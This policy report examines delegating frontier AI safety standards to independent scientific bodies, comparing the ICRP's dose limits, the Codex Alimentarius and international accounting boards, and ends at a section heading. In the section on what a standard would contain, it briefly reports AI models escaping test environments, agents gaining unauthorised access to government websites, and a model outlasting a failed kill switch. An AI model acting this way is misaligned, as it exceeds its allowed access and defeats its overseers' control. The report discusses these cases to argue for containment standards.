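# Delegating frontier AI safety standards to independent scientific bodies

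## What it means to delegate a safety standard

Governments set legal limits on many hazards that few ministers or legislators could measure themselves, and they often take those limits from outside experts. Rules on radiation at work follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. Food limits follow the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards, and climate policy draws on the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Some researchers want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that rely on them. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train such models, would follow safety standards written by an independent scientific body. "Delegating" can mean several things, however, and much of the disagreement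 about the idea depends on which meaning people have in mind.

### The chain from evidence to law

A safety rule usually starts as research, which is then assessed, turned into a recommendation, written into a standard, and adopted as a rule that inspectors can enforce. Different bodies tend to handle each step. The radiation dose limit for hospital radiologists is one example.

Scientists publish many studies on radiation every year. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), to which 31 countries appoint experts, reviews them and reports on the levels and effects of exposure, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains in *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013). UNSCEAR produces an assessment, which is an expert statement of what is known and how certain it is, without advice on what to do. *Radiation effects and sources*, a public guide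 that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) based on UNSCEAR's reports, includes a notice that it does not set, "or even recommend", safety standards.

The ICRP then recommends what should be done, but its advice binds nobody until a government acts on it. For people who work with radiation, ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the recommended ceiling as 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. (The millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for how much harm an exposure is likely to do.) The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then turns the advice into an international standard, a written requirement precise enough for compliance to be checked. According to IAEA slides, even this standard is not mandatory; the national rule is what applies in law.

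A government adopts a recommendation or standard by making it part of its own law or licence conditions, and may change it in the process. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) set the limit for workers at 20 mSv in any single year and kept averaging over five years only for special circumstances. In Britain, *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* similarly limit adult employees to 20 mSv in a calendar year, unless the employer can show that this is impracticable, in which case the limit is 100 mSv over five years and 50 mSv in any one year. A radiologist who received 30 mSv this year and 5 mSv in each of the next four would therefore satisfy the ICRP's recommendation but breach the ordinary British limit.

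The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) handles enforcement and treats a breach of a dose limit as an offence. *United-Kingdom health service trust prosecuted by health and safety executive*, by the HSE inspector Orr, describes a case under the earlier regulations of 1999. In August 2011 a National Health Service trust hired a radiologist who took biopsies while standing beside a running CT scanner. Managers could see from the images that his hands were in the X-ray beam, but they deferred to his apparent expertise. When the trust eventually gave him finger dosemeters, they recorded more than 500 mSv, the annual limit for skin, in two months. A magistrates' court fined the trust £30,000 in October 2013. The case depended on a device that measures the quantity the law restricts and on an inspector with the power to prosecute.

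### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The chain also involves two kinds of judgment, which a 1983 US report known as the "Red Book" separated into risk assessment and risk management. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* quotes the report's definition of risk assessment: "the characterization of the potential adverse health effects of human exposures to environmental hazards". Assessors establish whether an agent causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much exposure people receive, then combine the answers into an overall estimate. Risk management is the decision about how much of that risk to accept and what to do about it, which science can inform but not settle.

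The figure of 20 mSv illustrates the difference between estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to tolerate. According to the Health Physics Society, the ICRP compared several doses that a person might accumulate over a working life and judged that about 1 sievert (1,000 mSv) was tolerable, which is 20 mSv a year over fifty years. Epidemiologists can estimate how many additional cancers to expect at half a sievert or at two, but they cannot establish by further study that one sievert is the right amount to tolerate.

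ICRP's *Governance* openly describes the commission's system as based on current science and on "value judgements", which include ethics, the expectations of society and practical experience. HSE's *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording* says the British limits balance the risk of exposure against the benefits of using radiation. Administrative convenience also plays a part. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA) notes that the drafters of the current international and European standards tried to keep much of the old text, partly to spare governments the burden of revising their laws.

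So a body of experts decided how much risk was acceptable, and governments ratified the decision. The radiation system has still worked, perhaps because medical X-rays have familiar benefits that few people want to give up. Frontier AI is a harder case. How much a model raises the chance that an untrained person could make a dangerous pathogen is a difficult scientific question. But machine-learning researchers have no special authority to decide how large an increase a society should accept in return for faster medical research or an advantage over a rival country.

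### Agents, trustees and the reasons to delegate

A government that gives any part of this process to outsiders gives up some control. Majone (1998), in *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems*, examined why politicians accept that loss. Majone, a political scientist, thought legislators' lack of technical knowledge was an insufficient explanation, because they write extremely detailed tax law and can hire experts when they need them. Two other explanations are that delegation saves legislators the work of agreeing on details and lets them shift the blame when a policy fails. He thought both had some merit, but neither explained why European governments had rarely delegated in the past and now did so often.

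Majone's own answer was credible commitment. A legislature cannot bind its successors, so its long-term promises can always be reversed, and the people relying on them know this. Majone's example is the regulation of American utilities. Once a company had invested in equipment it could not move, cities were tempted to force its prices down, and companies that foresaw this had reason not to invest. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up utility commissions, which some economic historians explain as a way to stop cities from acting on that temptation. *Two logics of indirect governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) gives independent central banks as a more recent case.

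How much freedom the delegate should have depends on which of these reasons applies. An agent must follow the wishes of those who appointed it (its principals), while a trustee is appointed to use its own judgment, even against those wishes. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, treat the difference as one of degree. They measure a delegate's discretion as the powers it holds minus the controls its principals can still use to shape or annul its decisions, and they admit that nobody has identified the point at which an agent becomes a trustee. The same institution can be both. For example, the European Court of Justice's rulings on the EU's founding treaty bind the governments that created it, but the EU's legislators can respond to its rulings on an ordinary regulation by rewriting the regulation.

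Theory suggests that a government seeking credibility will loosen its controls, because a commitment it can easily undo has little credibility. But Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the European Commission and found, to his surprise, that statutory constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. Governments may want the benefits of a trustee while keeping some control.

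For frontier AI, the two motives call for different kinds of delegate. A government that lacks expertise can use an agent, which drafts standards but can be overruled by ministers. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that the geopolitical rewards of AI may leave states unwilling to regulate it adequately. A government in that position has a commitment problem, because it may promise to restrain its own leading companies and then relent when a foreign competitor catches up. Only a trustee, which ministers cannot overrule, helps with that problem, but a trustee that also decides how much risk the public must bear is the hardest kind of delegate to justify to voters.

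The ICRP does not fit either description well. Thatcher and Stone Sweet use "delegation" only for a formal legal transfer of policy-making authority, and the ICRP's recommendations become law only when governments choose to adopt them. Yet the ICRP has power because governments habitually do so, and it reports that legislation in most countries adheres closely to its recommendations.

### Static and dynamic reference

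The way a law refers to a standard can turn experts' advisory influence into the power to change the law. A static reference adopts one dated version of the standard, so later versions have no legal effect until the legislature acts again. A dynamic reference adopts whatever version is current, which in effect makes the experts trustees, even if the country began by only taking their advice, because they change the law whenever they revise the standard.

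European radiation law leans towards the static kind. The Council of the European Union wrote the dose limits into the directive itself and named specific ICRP publications as the source of its dose calculations. The European Commission may recommend new ICRP values, but they do not become law automatically. This keeps legislators in control but delays updates. The ICRP recommended a lower limit for the lens of the eye in April 2011; the EU directive followed in December 2013 and the British regulations in 2017.

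Six years may be acceptable for a hazard whose physics does not change, but it would be a very long time in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and finds general agreement that any technical threshold would need regular revision. One proposal has governments meeting at least once a year to revise the thresholds, while other researchers favour revision as often as every couple of months. No parliament legislates at that pace, so a frontier AI standard would push governments towards dynamic reference or towards giving a regulator the power to update the thresholds.

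### What a frontier AI standard would contain

Much of the present demand for standards comes from events in 2026. According to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger from such agents when he called for slower development and common safety standards among the laboratories.

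A standard that answered these concerns would need at least five parts. The first is a set of thresholds at which stricter duties begin. Most proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because regulators can measure it and it tends to rise with capability. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed starting points for international oversight that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. They describe compute as only an initial filter. Regulators ultimately want to know whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill in cyberattack or deception, or the ability to copy itself to other machines.

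The required tests are meant to find that out, but AI has no measuring tool comparable to the finger dosemeter. Small changes in a test's wording can considerably alter a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that success does not necessarily make a model dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty to cap training compute, would instead require developers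 to provide positive evidence of safety. When the evidence is weak, most decisions depend on which of these two rules applies, and choosing between them is a matter of risk management.

Containment would be the third part. Developers must run a model to test it, and the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any question of sale. A checkable rule might cover how a laboratory isolates a test system from the internet, who watches it, and how quickly staff must be able to stop it. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers shut it down by hand.

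For incident reporting, someone has to define which events count. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and an authority that received reports of them all would learn little. Australia's prime minister told the public in September about a June intrusion into a health-statistics portal, which suggests that reporting also needs a deadline.

Finally, the standard would set conditions for release. OpenAI cancelled one model in September because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself. The same month, Anthropic declined to submit a new model to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, which British practice allowed. No independent scientific body now writes binding standards for frontier AI, so developers largely make these decisions themselves, within any limits set by national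 law.

### The positions and what divides them

Those who would change this disagree about how much of the chain to hand over. Some favour an expert commission, modelled on the ICRP, that would recommend standards and leave each government free to adopt or reject them. Others want a treaty to give the standards force, as trade law does for the Codex. A more cautious group would have experts only assess the evidence, as the IPCC does for climate and as a UN scientific panel created in 2025 is meant to do for AI. Still others would not delegate to scientists at all, and would leave standards to elected governments or to an industry body such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up.

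These positions can overlap. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed both a commission to build scientific consensus and a separate organisation to set standards. They expected the commission to struggle with politicisation and a shortage of research, and the standard-setter to struggle to keep up with AI progress and persuade states to take part.

Disagreements about delegation are mainly over four questions. The first is whether the science is good enough to support a standard that anyone could check. The second is whether a scientific body could stay independent of developers, who hold the models, much of the expertise and a lot of money. The third is whether it could stay independent of governments, which would supply its mandate and might want their own companies to win. The fourth is whether governments would put the body's standards into law,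 and whether they could do it before the models in question were out of date.

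## An expert commission whose advice governments choose to adopt: the ICRP

The ICRP wrote the radiation dose limits that nearly all countries have put into law, although no treaty created it and no government has to follow its advice. It began in 1928 as a committee of an international congress of radiologists. Today it is a charity with a registered office in England and a small secretariat in Ottawa. It is probably the closest working model for a system in which scientists recommend AI safety standards and governments are free to refuse them.

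### Members and money

A Main Commission of thirteen people governs the ICRP. It sets the programme of work and approves every report. Under ICRP's *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016), only existing members can appoint new ones, by passing a resolution at one of their meetings. Governments and donors have no vote and cannot dismiss members. Before a term ends, a seat falls vacant only if its holder resigns, dies, becomes incapable, is disqualified under charity law or stops coming to meetings.

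Terms last four years, and members can serve again. The commission that ICRP (2025) announced for 2025 to 2029 has eight returning members and five new ones. Eight of the thirteen come from Europe, two from Japan, and one each from China, South Korea and the United States, with none from Africa or Latin America.

No government holds a seat on the ICRP, but some members work for public authorities. The chair, Werner Rühm, is affiliated with Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection. The ICRP's claim to independence is therefore that its members act as individual experts, whoever employs them.

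The ICRP's four standing committees cover radiation effects, dose calculation, medical uses and practical application. They oversee task groups, each of which normally writes a single report. ICRP (2026) lists 31 task groups that were active at the end of 2025, on subjects ranging from astronauts to radioactive waste disposal. A committee reviews each draft, the ICRP posts it online for public comment, and the Main Commission decides whether to approve it. Organisations with formal ties to the ICRP, such as the World Health Organization, can advise the Main Commission and take part in committee meetings, but cannot vote on the final text.

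The ICRP costs little to run. Its members are unpaid, and it reports only five full-time employees. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE INTERNATIONAL COMMISSION ON RADIOLOGICAL PROTECTION* gives its 2024 income as about £690,000 and its spending as £731,500, the third deficit in a row. Between 2016 and 2020, voluntary contributions made up 79% of its regular income, and publication royalties supplied the rest. The ICRP can operate on this budget because it relies largely on published research that others have paid for. An AI commission that had to test models itself would need much more money.

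Contributors to the ICRP include governments, companies, foundations and individuals, who give on the explicit understanding that they cannot influence its programme or its choice of members. The rule is sensible, but the ICRP has run at a loss for three years, which gives it some reason to keep its donors content. The rule also covers only gifts to the ICRP itself, not money that reaches members by other routes. Japanese electric utilities, for example, paid travel costs for some members.

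### From the evidence to a dose limit

The ICRP condenses the kind of evidence that UNSCEAR reviews into figures regulators can use. The current figures come from *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103), which replaced its 1990 recommendations.

The most important figure is the "detriment", an estimate of the total harm that a dose is likely to do. It starts with fatal cancers, adds non-fatal cancers and inherited disease weighted by severity, and adjusts for years of life lost. Publication 103 puts the detriment at about 5.7% per sievert for the whole population, averaged over ages 0 to 84 at the time of exposure, and 4.2% per sievert for adult workers, averaged over ages 18 to 64. The two differ mainly because the first includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation.

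The risk at a given dose can then be found by multiplying. The recommended limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, beyond natural background radiation and their own medical treatment. A person who received 1 mSv would take on an extra lifetime risk of 0.001 × 5.7%, or about 1 in 17,500. A worker who received 20 mSv would take on 0.02 × 4.2%, or about 1 in 1,200.

| | Member of the public | Adult worker |
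|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 1 mSv | 20 mSv (five-year average) |
| Detriment per sievert | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Lifetime risk added by one year at the limit | 0.0057% (1 in 17,500) | 0.084% (1 in 1,200) |
| Lifetime risk added by many years at the limit | 0.46% after 80 years (1 in 220) | 4.2% after 50 years (1 in 24) |

The risks in the last row are upper bounds that few people should approach, because the ICRP also asks employers and regulators to reduce doses below the limits wherever practical, which it calls optimisation. A hospital that kept all its staff at 19 mSv a year when a cheap screen would have halved their doses would be within the limit but would still be ignoring the ICRP's advice.

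The same calculation can be done for any dose. A limit of 10 mSv would give a worker a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,400, and a limit of 50 mSv about 1 in 480. Deciding which risk is tolerable, and therefore settling on 20 mSv, is a value judgment. The ICRP's limits also allow a worker roughly fifteen times the yearly risk of a member of the public. There are reasonable grounds for a gap, since workers are paid, know about the hazard and can wear dosemeters, while the public includes children and people who never agreed to any exposure. But the size of the gap is also a value judgment.

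The estimates can also change without the limits changing. In 2007 the ICRP raised its 1990 estimate of the risk of breast cancer and lowered its estimate of the risk of inherited disease, but it kept the 1990 limits. One of its task groups is now updating the calculation of cancer detriment, and another is studying what "reasonableness and tolerability" should mean. This division roughly matches the distinction between risk assessment and risk management, except that the same thirteen people approve both reports.

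The ICRP's constitution leaves the writing of regulations to national bodies, which can adapt them to their own countries. Most of the ICRP's influence comes through intermediaries, including the IAEA, the EU and the International Labour Organization, which refers to the ICRP's recommendations in connection with its convention on protecting workers from radiation. By the time a national legislator considers a dose limit, several other institutions have usually endorsed it. The ICRP could therefore report in its 2005 consultation draft that nearly all countries had adopted the 1990 limits in law. Exceptions include the United States, which still allows workers to receive up to 50 mSv a year.

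### The linear no-threshold assumption

All the risks in the table depend on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that harm rises in a straight line with dose, starting from zero. If it is right, half the dose carries half the risk, no dose is completely safe, and an employer can add up small doses over a career and treat the total as a measure of risk. The ICRP uses the model for cancer and inherited disease at doses below 100 mSv, which includes almost everything the dose limits govern.

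The model is hard to check at low doses. The clearest evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from larger doses, above all from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Suppose 10,000 people each received 10 mSv. The model predicts about six cases of serious harm. If a quarter of the group would have died of cancer anyway, chance alone could easily move that total of 2,500 deaths by forty or more in either direction, which would hide the six extra cases. By the usual statistical conventions, a study would need roughly nine million exposed people, and as many unexposed ones, to detect an effect of that size reliably.

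Because direct evidence is weak at low doses, scientists disagree about the shape of the line there. Some radiobiologists think the model exaggerates the danger, because cells can repair some damage, and that it leads governments to spend money and frighten people over trivial doses. Others point to studies of nuclear workers and suspect that the risk from small doses is at least as high as the ICRP assumes. For most cancers, the ICRP takes a middle course by halving the risk per sievert seen at high doses before applying it to low ones.

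The ICRP has been less willing to extrapolate in other cases. Evidence has emerged since 1990 that radiation also causes circulatory disease at doses above about 500 milligray (a unit of absorbed energy, which for X-rays corresponds to 500 mSv). The ICRP saw no agreed scientific basis for estimating this risk at lower doses and left it out of the detriment. It therefore assumes that the line continues down to zero for cancer, but has so far made no such assumption for circulatory disease. Both choices are defensible, but another group of competent experts might have chosen differently, which would have changed the official risk figures.

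The linear model is best understood as a working rule for regulators who cannot wait for the science to be settled. It is fairly cautious and easy to apply, and its assumptions are explicit. Frontier AI has no equivalent rule. An evaluator might find that an AI model completed 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks, but there is no accepted factor for converting that score into expected harm.

### Why this model appeals

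No state can block what an ICRP-style body publishes, which is one of the model's attractions. The Main Commission decides by majority vote, so no single member can stop a recommendation, and governments have no formal opportunity to weaken the text before it appears. They can reject it afterwards, but only in their own name, and anyone can read the original advice. A minister could still allow 40 mSv a year, for example, but would probably have to explain why.

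Because adoption is voluntary, the ICRP also never had to persuade countries to give up any power, which is usually the slowest part of building an international institution. Each government decides for itself and remains answerable to its own voters for the result. Britain and the EU used this freedom to set a stricter ordinary limit for workers than the ICRP's.

Another advantage is that rival countries can use the same advice. The ICRP's committee on doses for 2025 to 2029 includes specialists from Russia and Ukraine, and from China and the United States. A Russian scientist, Sergey Romanov, sat on the Main Commission until June 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members serve as experts rather than as delegates, which presumably makes it easier for them to keep meeting while their governments are enemies.

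Nuclear history gives some reason to think that countries would accept an advisory commission more readily than an international body that controls AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One group of researchers concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. A commission that only publishes recommendations controls no technology, so weaker countries would have much less to fear from it.

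The comparison with AI is imperfect because radiation dose limits have little effect on the balance of power between countries, while an AI standard might delay a model that a government wants for its intelligence services. AI science is also harder to share. Hatz describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. ICRP members mostly discuss published studies of cancer and dose, but members of an AI commission might need to discuss exactly how a model broke out of its test environment, which the American and Chinese governments would be reluctant to share.

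Hatz lists other objections to nuclear comparisons in general, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it shows what would not work and makes people take ambitious proposals more seriously. Showing what would not work seems the more relevant use here. The ICRP shows that a voluntary expert body can shape law almost everywhere, but the evidence on the hazard it addresses is mostly public, and states have little reason to compete over that hazard.

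### What scientists are asking for in AI

Scientists have begun to ask for parts of this arrangement. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former presidents and ministers, called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested that nations draft the red lines, scientists publish verifiable standards, global forums endorse them, and governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Unlike in radiation protection, governments would decide at the outset which risks were unacceptable, and scientists would work out how to tell whether a developer had crossed a line. The experts would then not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the judgment that is hardest for them to justify.

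On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a more specific demand about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA, a Singapore-based news outlet, they want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They say frontier models should at first be "air-gapped", meaning disconnected from outside networks, and should be subject to independent oversight. They want organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a more formal regime.

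David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the technology news site BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in AI and computer security. Riehl (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the drafters want developers to report every security incident in which containment fails, and want the reports eventually made public so that others can learn from them.

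Neither CNA nor Riehl reports who would appoint the body's members or pay for its work. Appointment and funding largely determine what kind of institution it would be. If governments appointed the members and could replace them, it would be closer to an agent. If the members chose their successors, as the ICRP's do, it would have the independence of a trustee, but it would lack a long record like the ICRP's to reassure people.

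The two tasks in the letter also need different powers. An ICRP-style commission could write the containment standards, because an inspector can check whether a system is isolated from a network, and a rule requiring isolation does not depend on a precise estimate of the harm an escape would cause. A registry is harder because it depends on companies reporting their own failures. A body that can only recommend cannot make them report, so national law would have to require it. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, so the registry might begin by collecting those reports.

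The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign the letter, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and are little evidence of existential danger. The signatories partly agree with him, since they attribute some of the breaches to a failure to follow ordinary cybersecurity practice. If LeCun is right, the case for a containment standard gets stronger, because engineering failures are the kind of problem that technical standards usually prevent. His view does more to weaken the claim that AI needs a new international body, since existing security standards and national regulators might be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, similarly considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

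Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has gone further than the scientists. Riehl reports that he has floated an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. A board that could regulate release would have much more power than the ICRP, so governments would presumably want more say in who sat on it.

### Accounting as an alternative design

Gadinis (2026), a law professor, proposes an independent standard-setter for a different reason in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He begins with the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which he reads as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. Any official in charge of a new AI agency would therefore serve at the president's pleasure, and the agency would be only as independent as the president allowed,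 whatever safeguards Congress wrote.

Gadinis also thinks that developers have already built much of what a regulator would demand. They publish frameworks naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let outsiders test models before release. In spring 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models at four laboratories. In his view, a written standard is still missing, as are auditors who can verify that each laboratory has met it. California had just registered its first inspectors when he wrote, and he asked what standard they were supposed to apply.

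His model for the missing part is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write common standards, and for about 25 years it operated as a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

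Governments adopt this board's work by choice, as they do the ICRP's, and the United States never adopted the international version. But its members are more clearly separated from the industry than the ICRP's unpaid volunteers, who keep their ordinary jobs. That is tolerable when the volunteers work at universities, hospitals and public agencies, but in AI many of the best-qualified people work for the companies that the standard would constrain. A board of full-time members who had given up those jobs would be more credible, although it would have to compete with very high salaries.

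Gadinis's history also shows that the club reformed under pressure from the SEC, which controlled access to the world's largest capital market and withheld something the accountants wanted. AI has no obvious counterpart to the SEC. A large market such as the EU could refuse to recognise weak standards, or insurers could refuse to cover developers that ignored good ones, but without such pressure, developers have little reason to accept a board they do not control.

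### Who holds such a body to account

The ICRP's members elect one another, so critics can object that it answers to nobody. Its defenders can reply that it has no power to abuse, because governments could ignore a foolish recommendation from the Main Commission.

Governments are free to reject the ICRP's advice, but they need their own experts to recognise when it is bad, and many countries have few specialists in radiation protection. The United States can disagree with the ICRP because it has the scientists to do so. A small country usually has no practical choice but to copy the international standard. The same would probably happen with AI, because few governments have experts who can assess a frontier model.

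Members must also declare their interests and leave the room when those might conflict with their duty to the ICRP. The accounts are public, and anyone can comment on a draft. These rules make corruption harder, but they do little to correct honest mistakes or to stop the commission from repeatedly electing people who share its assumptions. A scientist who thought the linear no-threshold model was badly wrong could submit a comment, but to join the Main Commission would need the votes of people who have long relied on the model.

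Self-election also protects whoever already controls the body. It keeps politicians and companies from replacing independent first members, but it also keeps everyone else from replacing first members who are too close to the developers. A new AI commission would have no earlier members to elect it, so someone outside would have to choose the founders. The ICRP avoided this problem when it became a charity because it had existed for decades and could list the charity's first thirteen members in the constitution.

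A veto like the one in Gadinis's accounting example would be a reasonable compromise. Scientists could nominate the members of an AI commission, and regulators from several countries could reject nominees but not change the text of a standard. Politics could still influence appointments. The SEC shares the accounting veto with other regulators, and according to Gadinis it now answers to the president. Sharing the veto among several governments would reduce each one's influence, but they would need a rule for overriding a government that objected to every candidate.

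## Expert advice given force by a trade treaty: the Codex Alimentarius

A government that rejects the ICRP's advice may have to explain why to its voters, but no foreign government can sue it. For about thirty years the same was true of the Codex Alimentarius, whose standards are also voluntary. Since a trade treaty took effect in 1995, a country with stricter food limits than the Codex has risked a complaint from its trading partners and, if it lost, tariffs on its exports. The treaty gave expert advice legal force without creating a world food regulator, which makes the Codex a tempting model for AI.

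### Experts assess, governments adopt

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s. Its members are more than 180 governments and the EU. They adopt standards on subjects ranging from pesticide residues to the labelling of tinned fish, but they rely on advice from scientists they do not appoint. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives, contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) does the same for pesticides. FAO and WHO choose the members of both bodies, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries.

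A Codex standard normally goes through eight steps, which usually take several years. The Commission decides that a standard is needed (step 1), and its secretariat arranges a first draft, which for a veterinary drug consists largely of the limits that JECFA has recommended (step 2). Governments and observers, including industry groups, send comments (step 3), and a specialist committee of government delegates revises the text (step 4). The Commission adopts it provisionally (step 5), and a second round of comments and revision follows (steps 6 and 7) before final adoption (step 8). If the draft is uncontroversial, the Commission can skip the second round. The Commission tries to reach consensus but can decide by a simple majority vote.

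The Codex separates risk assessment from risk management more clearly than the ICRP does. JECFA estimates how much of a drug a person can safely eat, and governments decide whether to set a standard and at what level. The drawback is that governments can delay or block a limit that the scientists consider well founded.

### From six volunteers to a limit on meat

Farmers in the United States and some other countries feed pigs and cattle ractopamine, a drug that makes the animals grow leaner. Drugs of this type can also make the human heart beat faster, so JECFA needed to know how much a person could eat without that effect. It relied on a trial in which six healthy men took single doses of up to 40 mg. The researchers saw no effect at 5 mg, and JECFA took this dose as the no-effect level. For a 75 kg man, it is about 67 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight.

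JECFA then divided 67 by a safety factor. The customary factor for human data is ten, which allows for people who are more sensitive than the volunteers. In 2004 JECFA used 50, a more cautious figure that suited such a small trial. This gave 1.34, which JECFA rounded down to an acceptable intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight a day.

Someone who weighs 60 kg can therefore eat 60 micrograms a day. The Codex limits, which the Commission adopted in 2012 after a close vote, are 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. JECFA checks such limits against a deliberately large daily helping of 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver, 50 g of kidney and 50 g of fat. A person who ate all of that at the maximum levels would take in 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 12 micrograms of ractopamine, a fifth of the allowance. This total leaves out breakdown products that the residue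 test does not measure.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, concluded in its *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009) that the human trial could not support an acceptable intake, so EFSA had no basis for proposing residue limits. Six subjects were too few, and one of them had left the trial after his heart began to race. If one person in ten reacted badly to 5 mg, a random group of six would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including no such person.

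JECFA and EFSA reviewed the same trial of six men but disagreed about whether a large safety factor can make up for thin data, and no further analysis of the trial could settle that. Choosing a safety factor of 50 rather than 10 or 500 means deciding how much doubt to tolerate, so the step that the Codex leaves to scientists still involves some risk management. AI evaluators would have the same difficulty. If a model failed to help any of six novices plan a cyberattack, they could not be confident that it would fail to help a seventh, and their field has no customary safety factor to apply.

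### How a voluntary text gained legal weight

The World Trade Organization (WTO) was established on 1 January 1995, and its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, took effect the same day. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, disease and unsafe food. Governments had long suspected one another of using such rules to protect their own farmers. The negotiators needed a way to tell genuine health measures from disguised trade barriers, and for food they chose the Codex.

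Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on international standards where these exist. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to the standard is "deemed to be necessary" to protect health and presumed lawful. A country that adopts the Codex limit for ractopamine in muscle can therefore reject meat containing 15 micrograms per kilogram, which is above that limit, with little risk of losing a dispute.

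Countries may also set stricter standards. Article 3.3 allows this if there is a scientific justification, or if the country has chosen a higher level of protection in accordance with Article 5. In either case, Article 5.1 requires the measure to be based on a risk assessment. So a government may set a limit of 2 micrograms, or ban the drug, if a risk assessment supports the decision. It must also avoid arbitrary differences in the risks it accepts from one product to another (Article 5.5), and it may not restrict trade more than it needs to (Article 5.6).

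When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has. The government must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar clause would be valuable for frontier AI, where the evidence is often incomplete. A government could restrict a model before anyone had proved it dangerous, but would then have to seek better evidence and review the restriction.

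The agreement also lets an exporting country demand an explanation if a measure that affects it is not based on an international standard, and the importing country must give one (Article 5.8). If the dispute reaches a WTO panel and involves scientific questions, the panel should take advice from experts it chooses in consultation with both sides (Article 11.2).

The Codex standards remained voluntary, but a country that departed from one now needed a defensible risk assessment. The agreement works much like a dynamic reference, because it refers to Codex standards in general rather than to a dated list. Each new standard therefore acquires this legal weight once the Commission adopts it, even for governments that voted against it. This gave governments more reason to fight over Codex texts, and in 1995 the Commission adopted its standards on growth hormones only by a narrow vote.

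### The beef-hormone dispute

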